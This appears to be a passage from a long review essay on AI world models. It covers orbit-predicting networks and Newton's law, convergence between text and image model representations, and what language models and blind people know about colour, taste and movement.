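| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times. The results support the conclusion that the network's predictions did not follow any one simple law. Symbolic regression has to return some formula, and when predictions follow no simple rule it returns whatever happens to fit, so the formulas in the table are not laws that the network had learned.

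The comparison was also unequal because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network could not determine the strength of the force from positions alone. The data omitted this information, which is a different problem from the network taking a shortcut. The researchers partly compensated by including two known forces from every test system. Two other results are harder to explain by this omission. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that mass didn't matter, and the network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can both be determined from the bodies' paths. The resulting formula, m₁/exp(r), gives a force that weakens with distance, but it isn't Newton's law.

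### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure came from how the experimenters had set up the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. Each token's representation started out random, so the network began with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues examined the published network, a linear probe could recover coordinates from the token representations with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that represents position this poorly would have difficulty calculating distances, and therefore the forces that depend on them.

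To see what determines the quality of this map, they trained small networks on simple waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the error was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the positions less precise.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse, and Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When the network predicts an orbit step by step, each prediction becomes part of the next input, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs.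 With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers beat those that used bins at every size of training set.

Even with better prediction, the network did not recover Newton's forces until a third change limited how many earlier positions it could use. The researchers used linear probes to look for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation, and for the gravitational force.

| Positions the network could use | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
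|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

and the acceleration is proportional to the force. A network that can use only two positions has to calculate the last term, because the rest is simple arithmetic. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

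So the original failure depended on design as well as data. But the repairs don't show that a network would find Newton's laws by itself. Ordinary numbers and noisy training are general techniques that might occur to anyone, but limiting the context to two positions is an assumption about physics, which Liu and colleagues chose because they knew the answer. A developer going by the training results would have chosen a longer context, because those networks predicted orbits more accurately, though they did it by fitting ellipses.

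The reply also tested an easier problem, because all its simulated planets orbited a star of the same mass. The network had to learn one star's pull, not how gravity depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on a reading test, whereas the original network had failed a transfer test.

Some evidence suggests that networks can find a physicist's method without such help. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on oscillators, such as a weight on a spring, that internally computes the matrix exponential, the standard mathematical tool for such problems.

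In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) suggest that the test was at fault, because fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network without changing it. The probe recovered the inverse-square force in unfamiliar systems with correlations above 0.90, but after fine-tuning the correlation was about 0.05. The fine-tuned network relied on quantities that stay constant within an orbit, such as mass, and had discarded those that change, such as distance. This fits the formulas in the 2025 study, three of which contain a mass but no distance. Damage from fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the failure, though, because a network that already used the force to predict orbits should have learned it easily from a few examples.

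The most recent results show that prediction and force are only loosely connected. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins but also trained the network to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the average squared error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14, although the unmodified network's results varied widely between training runs. Another version predicted changes in each planet's position relative to its star. Adding a component that compares the positions and motions of pairs of bodies reduced that version's error from 0.20 to 0.06.

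A different version learned forces best. It also used positions relative to the star, and had extra training on how its representations change over time. It raised the average agreement with the true direction of the force from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is a right angle. A score of 0.54 is still equivalent to an error of about 57 degrees.

### Whether Kepler was wrong

Kepler's description is correct for these orbits, so fitting ellipses doesn't make the network a failure. For a single planet and a fixed star, Newton's laws imply Kepler's ellipses, so both descriptions give the same orbits. When the star's mass is fixed, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the force. The description found by the network with 100 positions is also better for forecasting, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

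The difference matters when something disturbs the planet, such as a push from a passing object. A calculation based on forces needs only two positions after the push to predict the new path, while an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Kepler's description also doesn't cover planets that pull noticeably on one another. Vafa says in the MIT article that Kepler's and Newton's models both worked well on one task, but Newton's ideas could "generalize to new tasks".

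Whether a world model is wrong therefore depends partly on its intended use. Training a network only on undisturbed orbits does not favor learning forces over other ways of predicting those orbits. Newton had evidence from falling objects and the tides as well as from planets, and one law for all of them was simpler than a separate rule for each.

By the same standard, the network with two positions isn't fully Newtonian either. For example, if a star suddenly lost more than half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape. A network that had learned the pull of only one star would predict that the planet stayed in orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism should cope with situations unlike its training data.

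### From one kind of record to many

Each of these networks learned from one kind of record, whereas a language model is trained on text about orbits, rockets, tides and Newton's law itself. A deeper rule lowers the loss in more places when the records are more varied, so an orbit network's failure does not show that a language model would fail too. However, text resembles championship games more than random ones, because people seldom write down everything that could be done.

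Vafa and colleagues tested language models directly in both studies. In 2024 they used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. The low score shows that GPT-4 could not use a model of the seats consistently, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 had no such model, since the taxi network could fail this kind of test while representing the right place.

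In 2025, researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force on it at 10 of them. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun, but called the force only an "Outcome". The models had to fill in the missing values for each of five solar systems. Within one system the masses don't change, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, and one known value is enough to work out the constant. But most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. Although all three models had surely read that law many times, they failed to recognise that it applied to numbers that weren't labelled as a force.

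## Whether text models and image models arrive at the same structure

Researchers could check the taxi network against a real street map and the orbit network against a known law, but nobody has a comparable reference for the world behind ordinary text and photographs. A less direct test is to compare a model trained only on text with one trained only on images. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog have almost nothing in common as data, but dogs partly caused both. If each model has learned something about the common cause, the two should organise things in similar ways. There is no obvious reason to expect this similarity if each has learned only the quirks of its own records.

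In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on one statistical model of reality. Critics had compared language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues used the same allegory for the opposite conclusion, treating text and images as different shadows of the same reality. They gave three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

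They also gave a mathematical argument about an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of discrete events. A network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, happened close together in time. Its best solution is to give them representations f(a) and f(b) such that

f(a) · f(b) = association(a, b) + constant

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The association is the same measure that explains why the names of the months form a circle, but for observations instead of words. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one text, and that no two events produce the same image or the same text. The associations are then the same for images as for texts, so both networks end up with the same similarities.

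The proof by Huh and colleagues assumes that every event leaves a different record, which assumes away most of what is in dispute. A perfect reader could then always tell which event had happened, so the records would omit nothing. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails for records that lose information. They doubt that words can convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in freedom of speech. They expect such losses to limit how far text and image models converge, but leave open whether the limit matters in practice.

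### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can compare a text model with an image model by checking which items each one places close together. They can't compare the representations number by number, because the representations differ in length and their entries have no common meaning. The image model receives a set of pictures and the text model receives their captions. For each item, the researcher lists the k nearest neighbours in each model and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average share over all the items.

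Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures and k = 1.

| Item | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the text model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | Boat off a beach | Cat on a sofa |
| Boat off a beach | Dog on a beach | Dog on a beach |
| Wolf in snow | Skier in snow | Dog on a beach |
| Skier in snow | Wolf in snow | Boat off a beach |
| Cat on a sofa | Dog on a beach | Dog on a beach |

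The models agree about the boat and the cat, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Choosing neighbours at random would give 0.25 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours. The image model puts more weight on sand and snow, and the text model on the kind of thing in the picture, but neither has made a mistake. The score depends heavily on k. With k = 4, every list would contain all the other items, and the score would be 1 whatever the models had learned.

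Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Chance would give an agreement score of about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with image models, and more detailed captions also increased agreement. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two lists of ten shared fewer than two items on average. Huh and colleagues did not claim to know whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

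### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. The first affects scores that compare overall geometry, meaning the similarities between all pairs of items at once. If two unrelated models each use d numbers to represent each of n items, a common score of this kind rises roughly in proportion to d/n, which was as high as 8 in the comparisons with 1,024 pictures. The second is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

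To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own descriptions, and again recorded the best score over all the layers. Repeating this many times gave a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. If the real score is s, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, for example, becomes 0.125.

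Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall geometric similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near which, but not on a common overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports a link between performance and similarity only for the shared-neighbour measure.

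These correlations don't measure how much the models agree, though. A correlation of 0.85 means that better language models agree more with vision models, but the agreement could still be low for all of them.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be a lorry because there is no closer match. The lorry will then be the nearest neighbour in both models, even if they measure the similarity between cars very differently. In April 2026, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by finding the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger sets, comparing the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama.

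| Items to choose neighbours from | Agreement on ten neighbours | Agreement on the nearest one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In the larger sets, the vision model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption that names the same make. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

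A lower score is expected on the enlarged sets, because finding the same ten items among millions is a much harder test. But two models trained on the same kind of data, whether images or text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on those sets. The score of 0.008 is also far above chance, which would give less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, however dense the set.

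When each list of neighbours was 1% of the set, agreement between text and images stayed about the same at every set size. The original study used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured fairly coarse agreement. The "local" agreement that survived the correction in February was also fairly coarse.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether stronger ones still agree more with vision models. The old trend partly continued when they measured strength by commonsense text completion and next-token prediction. When they used tests of reasoning and general knowledge instead, recent models agreed less with the vision model DINOv2 than the trend predicted, and agreement appeared to level off.

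If text and vision models disagree because captions omit things, fuller captions should increase their agreement. In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues tested this by having Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Agreement rose at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. By a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of items, text and vision models then agreed only 51% to 58% as well as two vision models did. Language models agreed closely with one another about the same captions, so the remaining details were not just noise. The researchers conclude that both kinds of model represent fine detail consistently but arrange it differently.

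Their further conclusion, that the two kinds of model share only coarse structure, is less secure. Within a single category, agreement between text and images reached 77% to 85% of the level for two vision models. Between the averages of whole categories, the correlation was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By these figures, the shortfall is about as large for coarse structure as for fine structure. In the larger sets, the two kinds of model rarely give the same closest match out of millions, but they may still share much of their structure within categories.

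### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that the February study had mixed up two questions. The study's local measure was based on which items are neighbours, whereas its global measures depended on distances or similarities. The local and global results could therefore differ because of the scale or because only the global measures used exact numbers.

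They separated the two with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links. Each model has its own tree, and the new score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, regardless of the links' length. After the same correction for size, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would explain, on neighbours and on trees, and agreement generally rose with the size of the models.

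The researchers then gave less credit for a shared link when the models disagreed about its length. After rescaling, if the two lengths are x and y, the credit is

exp( −|log x − log y| / τ )

where a smaller τ is stricter (this τ has nothing to do with the earlier threshold). The second column below is a worked illustration, and the others give the share of the original agreement that remained.

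| τ | Credit if the lengths differ by 10% | Left for neighbours | Left for trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

As You and colleagues point out, some decline is inevitable, and the strictest row gives almost no credit when the lengths differ by more than a few per cent. More tellingly, the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models are converging, at both scales, on which items are related, but much less on the distances between them.

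The tree is a less independent test of global structure than it appears. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. This probably helps explain the 0.968 correlation between the tree scores and neighbour scores. You et al. also used the original 1,024 pictures. Their result refines the February finding, but it doesn't answer the objection that a set of this size can reveal only coarse agreement.

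### Why separate models might become similar

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation using artificial languages. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. The symbol expands into two others, each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. Two languages use the same rules for the upper levels but different rules and symbols for the lower ones. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same upper structure, much as a photograph and its caption might have the same subject.

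The best way to predict the next token is to work up from the words to the hidden symbols, then back down. A network that does this should represent translations most similarly in its middle layers, where it has inferred the shared symbols. Trained transformers followed this pattern, and so did separate transformers that had each learned only one of the languages. These separate transformers are the closest parallel to a text model and an image model. The similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels and when the networks had more training data.

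Networks trained on different languages never matched completely, because each still needs the details of its own language to predict the next word. If the theory extends to images, some gap between text and vision models is expected even if both have found the same underlying structure.

Doshi and colleagues also found that a network can arrange two languages similarly without using the same coordinates for both. They trained a probe to read a shared symbol from the network's representations of one language, then applied it to the other. The probe worked well only if the network had seen enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Without mixed sentences, training on a large amount of data made the arrangements similar, but a probe trained on one language still could not read the other. Similarly, a text model could have an arrangement much like a vision model's and still need a translator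 to use the vision model's output.

The experiment shows that a shared hidden cause is enough to make separate networks similar. But the researchers built the shared hierarchy into the data, and they did not test their suggestion that the result extends to images.

### Finding the pairs without any examples

If two models arrange items similarly enough, it should be possible to match the items across the models without knowing which go together. Someone with two unlabelled maps of the same ten towns could match the towns by comparing the distances between them. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried this with images and words in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*.

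One study averaged a vision model's representations of many images in each category, and a language model's representations of several phrases for it. It then measured the distances between the categories in each model, and looked for the matching of categories that made the two sets of distances most alike. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 matchings, few enough to find the best one exactly, and guessing would get 10% of the categories right on average. With DINOv2, which learned only from images, and one language model, 80% of the matches were correct on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With DINOv2 and another language model, 100% were correct on CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories.

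Larger sets were harder to match. The method accurately matched some groups of up to about 40 categories, but the researchers had used the correct pairs to select groups on which the models already agreed. The matching failed with other categories. In a more demanding test, a computer sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters without labels, and the researchers then matched the clusters to words. The best combination classified 51.1% of the images correctly.

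Some of the agreement may not depend on learning. Schnaus and colleagues also compared text representations with raw pixel values and with the output of untrained vision networks. Shuffling the image-text pairs reduced the agreement in both cases, so even pixels and untrained networks share some structure with text, though less than trained networks do. Pictures of animals, for instance, often have green backgrounds, which makes them resemble one another even before a model has learned to recognise animals.

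Matching works on a much larger scale between two text models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used models that turn a whole passage into one representation, called an embedding. They trained a translator on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another. The translator learned to produce embeddings that a second network, trained to detect translations, could not easily distinguish from genuine ones. It also had to preserve the distances between passages and recover each original embedding after translating it to the other model's form and back.

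On new passages from the same source, mostly questions and Wikipedia text, the translator's output was closer to the correct embedding than to any other of 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The translator did nearly as well on tweets for most pairs. On medical records, its accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% and was below 15% for many pairs. Three of the models were already so similar that matching worked almost perfectly without a translator. Jha and colleagues show that text models often share a detailed structure, at least for the kind of text the translator has seen. We would expect the same result if the structure came from the text itself, so it doesn't show how much of the structure comes from the world.

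### Asking a text model to imagine

The comparisons between text and images mostly used a text model's representation of a short caption. Wang and colleagues found that telling a text-only model to "see" a caption moved it closer to a vision model, but only when the model could write more. They had Qwen3 models continue captions for 128 tokens and averaged the representations over the continuation. This increased agreement with a vision model even without a special instruction. An instruction to imagine seeing the scene increased it further and reduced agreement with an audio model, while an instruction to imagine hearing the scene had the opposite effect. When the models received either instruction but did not continue the caption, agreement fell.

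One caption read only "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction, Qwen3 wrote that this was a local delicacy, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a skink from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to imagine seeing it, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings such as shrimp, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other dishes.

Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered the agreement, so the effect depends on details that suit the scene and not just on visual vocabulary. Removing sensory words from the continuations also lowered the agreement. The instruction to imagine had a small practical benefit, raising a text model's score from 64.8 to 67.1 when it answered questions about pictures from their captions alone.

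This is a modest point against the omission claim, because the caption didn't mention an omelette but the model had learned from other text what the dish usually contains. However, the model can supply only what is typical. If the cook had left the shrimp out of the dish in this photograph, the model couldn't tell from the caption.

### The world, or the people who record it

Agreement with a vision model can test the omission claim only for facts that images contain. A photograph of a sticking door doesn't show how hard to push it, so a text model and a vision model could agree while both lack that fact. The results show that text contains much of the same structure as images for the broad kinds of things people photograph. Few critics of text-only training would have denied, for example, that cats resemble dogs more than aeroplanes in both text and images.

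Disagreement between a text model and an image model is also weak evidence that one of them omits information. Two libraries can hold the same books, but if one shelves them by author and the other by subject, a book will have different neighbours in each. A language model that places a car beside others of the same make may still represent the angle of the photograph, if the caption mentions it. Training a probe to recover the angle would be a better test than comparing neighbours.

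Blind matching is more relevant to the ambiguity claim. On CINIC-10, the correct matching of ten words to ten image categories fitted the relations within each set better than any of the other 3,628,799 possible matchings. Text evidently constrains how these categories are arranged. However, Schnaus and colleagues note that a symmetrical structure could have several equally good matchings, and many categories did not match reliably. The result also leaves open whether a correct matching would settle what the words refer to.

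Even where the models agree, the cause may be human habits. Wedding dresses and tiered cakes appear together in photographs and in writing, partly because people rarely record either except at weddings. A model could learn the pairing from albums and captions while learning very little about cakes. Koepke and colleagues consider agreement on broad categories unsurprising because the text and images come from overlapping parts of the internet. Huh and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI researchers favour designs that imitate human reasoning, which could push their models towards the same human-like representations.

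Philosophical critics draw a similar distinction. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data have a similar structure, but rejects the inference that this structure reflects an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that measures based on correlation cannot determine what a representation is about.

The habits of photographers and writers partly reflect the world, since the world limits what people can record. Boats appear near water in photographs and stories because boats float. Researchers could better separate the influence of habit from that of the world by training a vision model on images that nobody chose to take, such as frames from fixed cameras at random times. If that model still agreed with a text model, photographers' habits could not explain the agreement, though writers' habits would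 still affect the text.

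## What text teaches about colour, taste and movement

The omission claim should be strongest for how things look, taste and move, because people learn this through their senses and muscles and rarely need to explain it. Researchers can test the claim by studying what people know about a sense they have never had, or by comparing language models with people.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

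According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. The 17th-century philosopher John Locke was therefore too pessimistic in thinking that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. On his view, a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but think that "yellow" meant their texture.

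Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They compared how often each group put the same two animals together. The correlation between the groups, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one, but the blind participants did not form these groupings.

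This is puzzling if blind people learn about appearance mainly from descriptions, because colour was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their labels for shapes were long and varied. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is.

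The errors fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Blind participants were also more likely to say that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. They were right, though the scales are too fine to see easily. Colour is much harder to infer in this way, since polar bears, swans and sheep have little in common except being white.

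In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied that people may rarely mention a colour even when it is easy to name. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. Only 25% of the colours mentioned were the animal's typical colour, and for 23 of the animals the colour mentioned most often was untypical, as in "white elephant". Blind people may therefore give inconsistent answers about colour because they hear inconsistent descriptions. Ostarek and colleagues add that people have to learn that a crow is a bird, probably from language, so inference can't fully replace description.

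The subtitles are good evidence of reporting bias in speech, and the sorting experiment suggests that this bias affects what listeners know. But dialogue is a small part of the written record. Encyclopedias and children's books describe elephants as grey, and a language model is trained on far more of them than any person reads.

Blind people do better on questions about how colour works than on the colours of particular things. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people for a common colour of various objects, and how likely two objects of the same kind were to match. As Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, sighted people agreed more about the colours, but the two groups did equally well at judging whether objects would match. Both thought that two fire engines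 were more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. Some blind participants thought that polar bears were black, to absorb heat in the cold. The fur isn't black, but the skin underneath is, and the reasoning is sensible.

### The other senses

Blind people are an imperfect guide to what a text-only model could learn, because they have other senses. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that people can learn size and shape by touch as well as by sight. Even someone who has never touched a bear knows what fur and legs feel like. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that, in an experiment, blind people used gestures as often as sighted people to represent objects they could handle, but less often for animals and other things they couldn't. Touch may therefore explain much of the high agreement about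 animals' shapes.

Colour is a cleaner test, because nothing a person can hear or touch corresponds to it. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours 60 artificial objects were likely to have. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 on average with those of either blind or sighted individuals.

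Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all expected more colours where colour helps an object serve its purpose. For example, they expected more in a fairy-tale book than in an instruction manual. Blind people often explained their estimates by what the maker wanted, while sighted people could also recall a book they owned. GPT-4 explained its estimate for manuals by referring to "most I've seen", which imitates a sighted person's explanation and isn't evidence of how it reached the number.

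Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but other researchers report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images too. We therefore can't tell from GPT-4's answers how much it learned about colour from text alone.

### Rating words by sense and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison. It compares four language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings that psychologists collected from thousands of people. Some of the ratings cover six senses, including sensations inside the body, and movements of five parts of the body. For example, people rate from 0 to 5 how much they experience "flower" by smelling it, or through movements of the hands and arms. The other ratings cover seven general features, such as how pleasant a word's meaning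 is and how easy it is to picture.

The models kept producing disclaimers about having no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experienced each thing. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements. General features like pleasantness didn't always have higher correlations, though. The correlation for how exciting a word is was only 0.64.

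Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other.

| Model | Trained on images | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
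| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The two text-only models did not reach this standard for any sense or movement, as the omission claim predicts. GPT-4's ratings for sight, touch and hand movements matched a typical person's more closely than another person's did. Because individuals vary, a model that gives an average answer can agree with each of them fairly well, which makes GPT-4's result less impressive than it sounds.

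Training on images may explain part of GPT-4's advantage. It improved most on GPT-3.5's agreement with people for the features most closely related to vision, including touch. How closely a feature relates to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between features, compared with 26% for Google's Gemini and PaLM 2. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that handles only text, did about as well as GPT-4, so images can't be necessary for that level of agreement.

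They suggest two reasons why movement was the hardest. People may write about it less, which is the omission claim, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, which is closer to the passivity claim. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. They also contain very little physical information. A model that rates "door" highly for hand movements has learned how people classify doors, but it may not have learned how hard to push one.

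### Knowledge or a way of answering

In February 2026, Wu, Conde and colleagues tried to close the gap by training GPT-4o-mini on human ratings (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*). The model had already learned from images as well as text, yet before this extra training, its ratings of how visual a word is had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. A model that can describe photographs surely knows something about what is visible, so poor agreement on ratings is weak evidence of missing knowledge.

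Each word has a list of 11 ratings from people and another from the model, with one rating for each sense or movement. The researchers calculated the distance between the lists for every pair of words, separately for people and the model. The main measure is the correlation between the two sets of distances. To score well, a model has to put "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses", although pasta and roses both have a strong smell.

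| Training | Agreement on English words | Agreement on Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Training on the Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, also improved agreement on movement in English, from about 0.1 to about 0.35. However, training on questions and answers about sensory information helped little, and the model's ratings did not improve on 5 of the 11 features. For touch, it raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.53, while training on English ratings raised it to 0.83. Taste improved least with the English ratings, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues think this is because people rate most words close to zero for taste, which leaves little to learn from.

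The knowledge may have been latent, meaning that GPT-4o-mini already had it and the ratings only taught it how to report it, or the ratings may have supplied it. The first possibility better explains the improvement on individual words. Before the extra training, the model gave "shouter" similar ratings for everything. Afterwards, it gave high ratings for hearing and for movements of the mouth, as people do. Ratings of other words could not have taught it that shouters use their mouths unless it already had information about what a shouter was.

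The ratings must also have taught the model something, probably how people turn such knowledge into numbers. Nothing about shouting determines whether its score for hearing should be 3 or 5. This would explain why questions and answers helped so little, since they taught the model about the senses but not how people use the scale. It would also explain the transfer to Dutch, because a model that already connects "shouter" with its Dutch equivalent could use the scale the same way for both.

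Neither reading supports a strong version of the omission claim. If the knowledge was latent, GPT-4o-mini had learned it from its earlier training data. If the ratings supplied it, people's ratings of 2,358 English words were enough to fill much of the gap. But the test measured only agreement with ratings, so it doesn't show that the model became better at predicting how a lemon tastes or a door moves.

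### What models say without prompting

Models also seem to contain more information about human experience than their answers normally show. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) tested 21 models on 293 abstract nouns. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all three of which can process images. Each model listed four properties, situations or associations for every noun. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

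The researchers classified the answers as related to the senses and movement, to emotions and other inner states, to social life, or only to other words. They then tested whether the models used each category for the same words as people did. The best model had an average correlation of 0.37 with people, while two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97 with each other. The models gave too many word associations and too few emotions. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

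The people in the original experiment responded to German words, while the models received English translations, which may have lowered the agreement. But a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result, with agreement of at most 0.33 between models and people, compared with 0.91 between people.

The gap was much smaller when the researchers directly asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as taste, emotion and self-motion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better on this task. The researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these categories. Strengthening a feature made the model list more properties of the matching kind.

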